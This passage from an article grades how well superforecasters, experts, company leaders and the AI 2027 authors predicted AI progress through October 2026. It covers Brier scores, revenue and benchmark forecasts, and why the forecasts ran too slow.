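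They did overestimate public concern, as *AI 2027* did. People who think about AI all day may find it hard to imagine how little other people think about it.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened:

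(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

Lower scores are better, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but the results don't suggest much skill at predicting these ratings. Most of the error came from weapons, where respondents underestimated how much a chatbot could help someone with little training.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

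Todd compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has admitted something similar about the people his institute surveys.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result | Error | Graded by |
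|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow | Todd |
| Most of the institute's panel | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April | Too slow | Todd |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 | Too slow, if the proof holds | Todd |
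| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too slow | Himself |
| AI Digest respondents | Three companies earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| *AI 2027* | The scenario's own schedule | 70% to 90% of the pace | Too fast | Its authors |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November | Estimated at 1.7 times | Too slow | Its authors |
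| AI company leaders | Events six months away | Took 6 to 18 months | Slightly too fast | Todd |

(When the institute asked about time horizons in April, it gave the longest as 1.5 hours, probably because METR hadn't yet published its result for the newest model.)

The errors also differ in size. If progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace, the predicted dates are too early by a factor of 1.3. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, four to five years later. It reached 94% in about 13 months, so his forecast was too slow by a factor of roughly four or five, although he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but the best AI had already scored 53% a year before that date.

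Mathematics is an extreme case, though. The famous problem in the table is one of the Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution. By October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

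Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Kokotajlo also wrote in the 2021 essay that AI wouldn't raise economic growth in 2026. The panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than the one on mathematics. Some forecasters underestimated revenue growth, but Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

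Todd found that company leaders' predictions were only slightly too optimistic, which is surprising given their financial interest in making bold ones. The result depends on which of their statements one counts. Kokotajlo told Collier that several people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now. In January 2026, according to Observer, Amodei said that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. This is one of his more precise predictions, and it will soon come due.

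Todd says a big reason for his early errors was uncertainty about the trend. Test scores had begun to rise faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how steady progress shows up in test scores. If a step of progress doubles a score from 2% to 4%, an equal step takes a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate after that. Many other forecasters probably faced the same choice between the two trends, so the many forecasts that were too slow may reflect one shared mistake more than many separate ones. If progress had returned to its earlier rate, most of these groups' forecasts would look much better, and *AI 2027* would look much worse.
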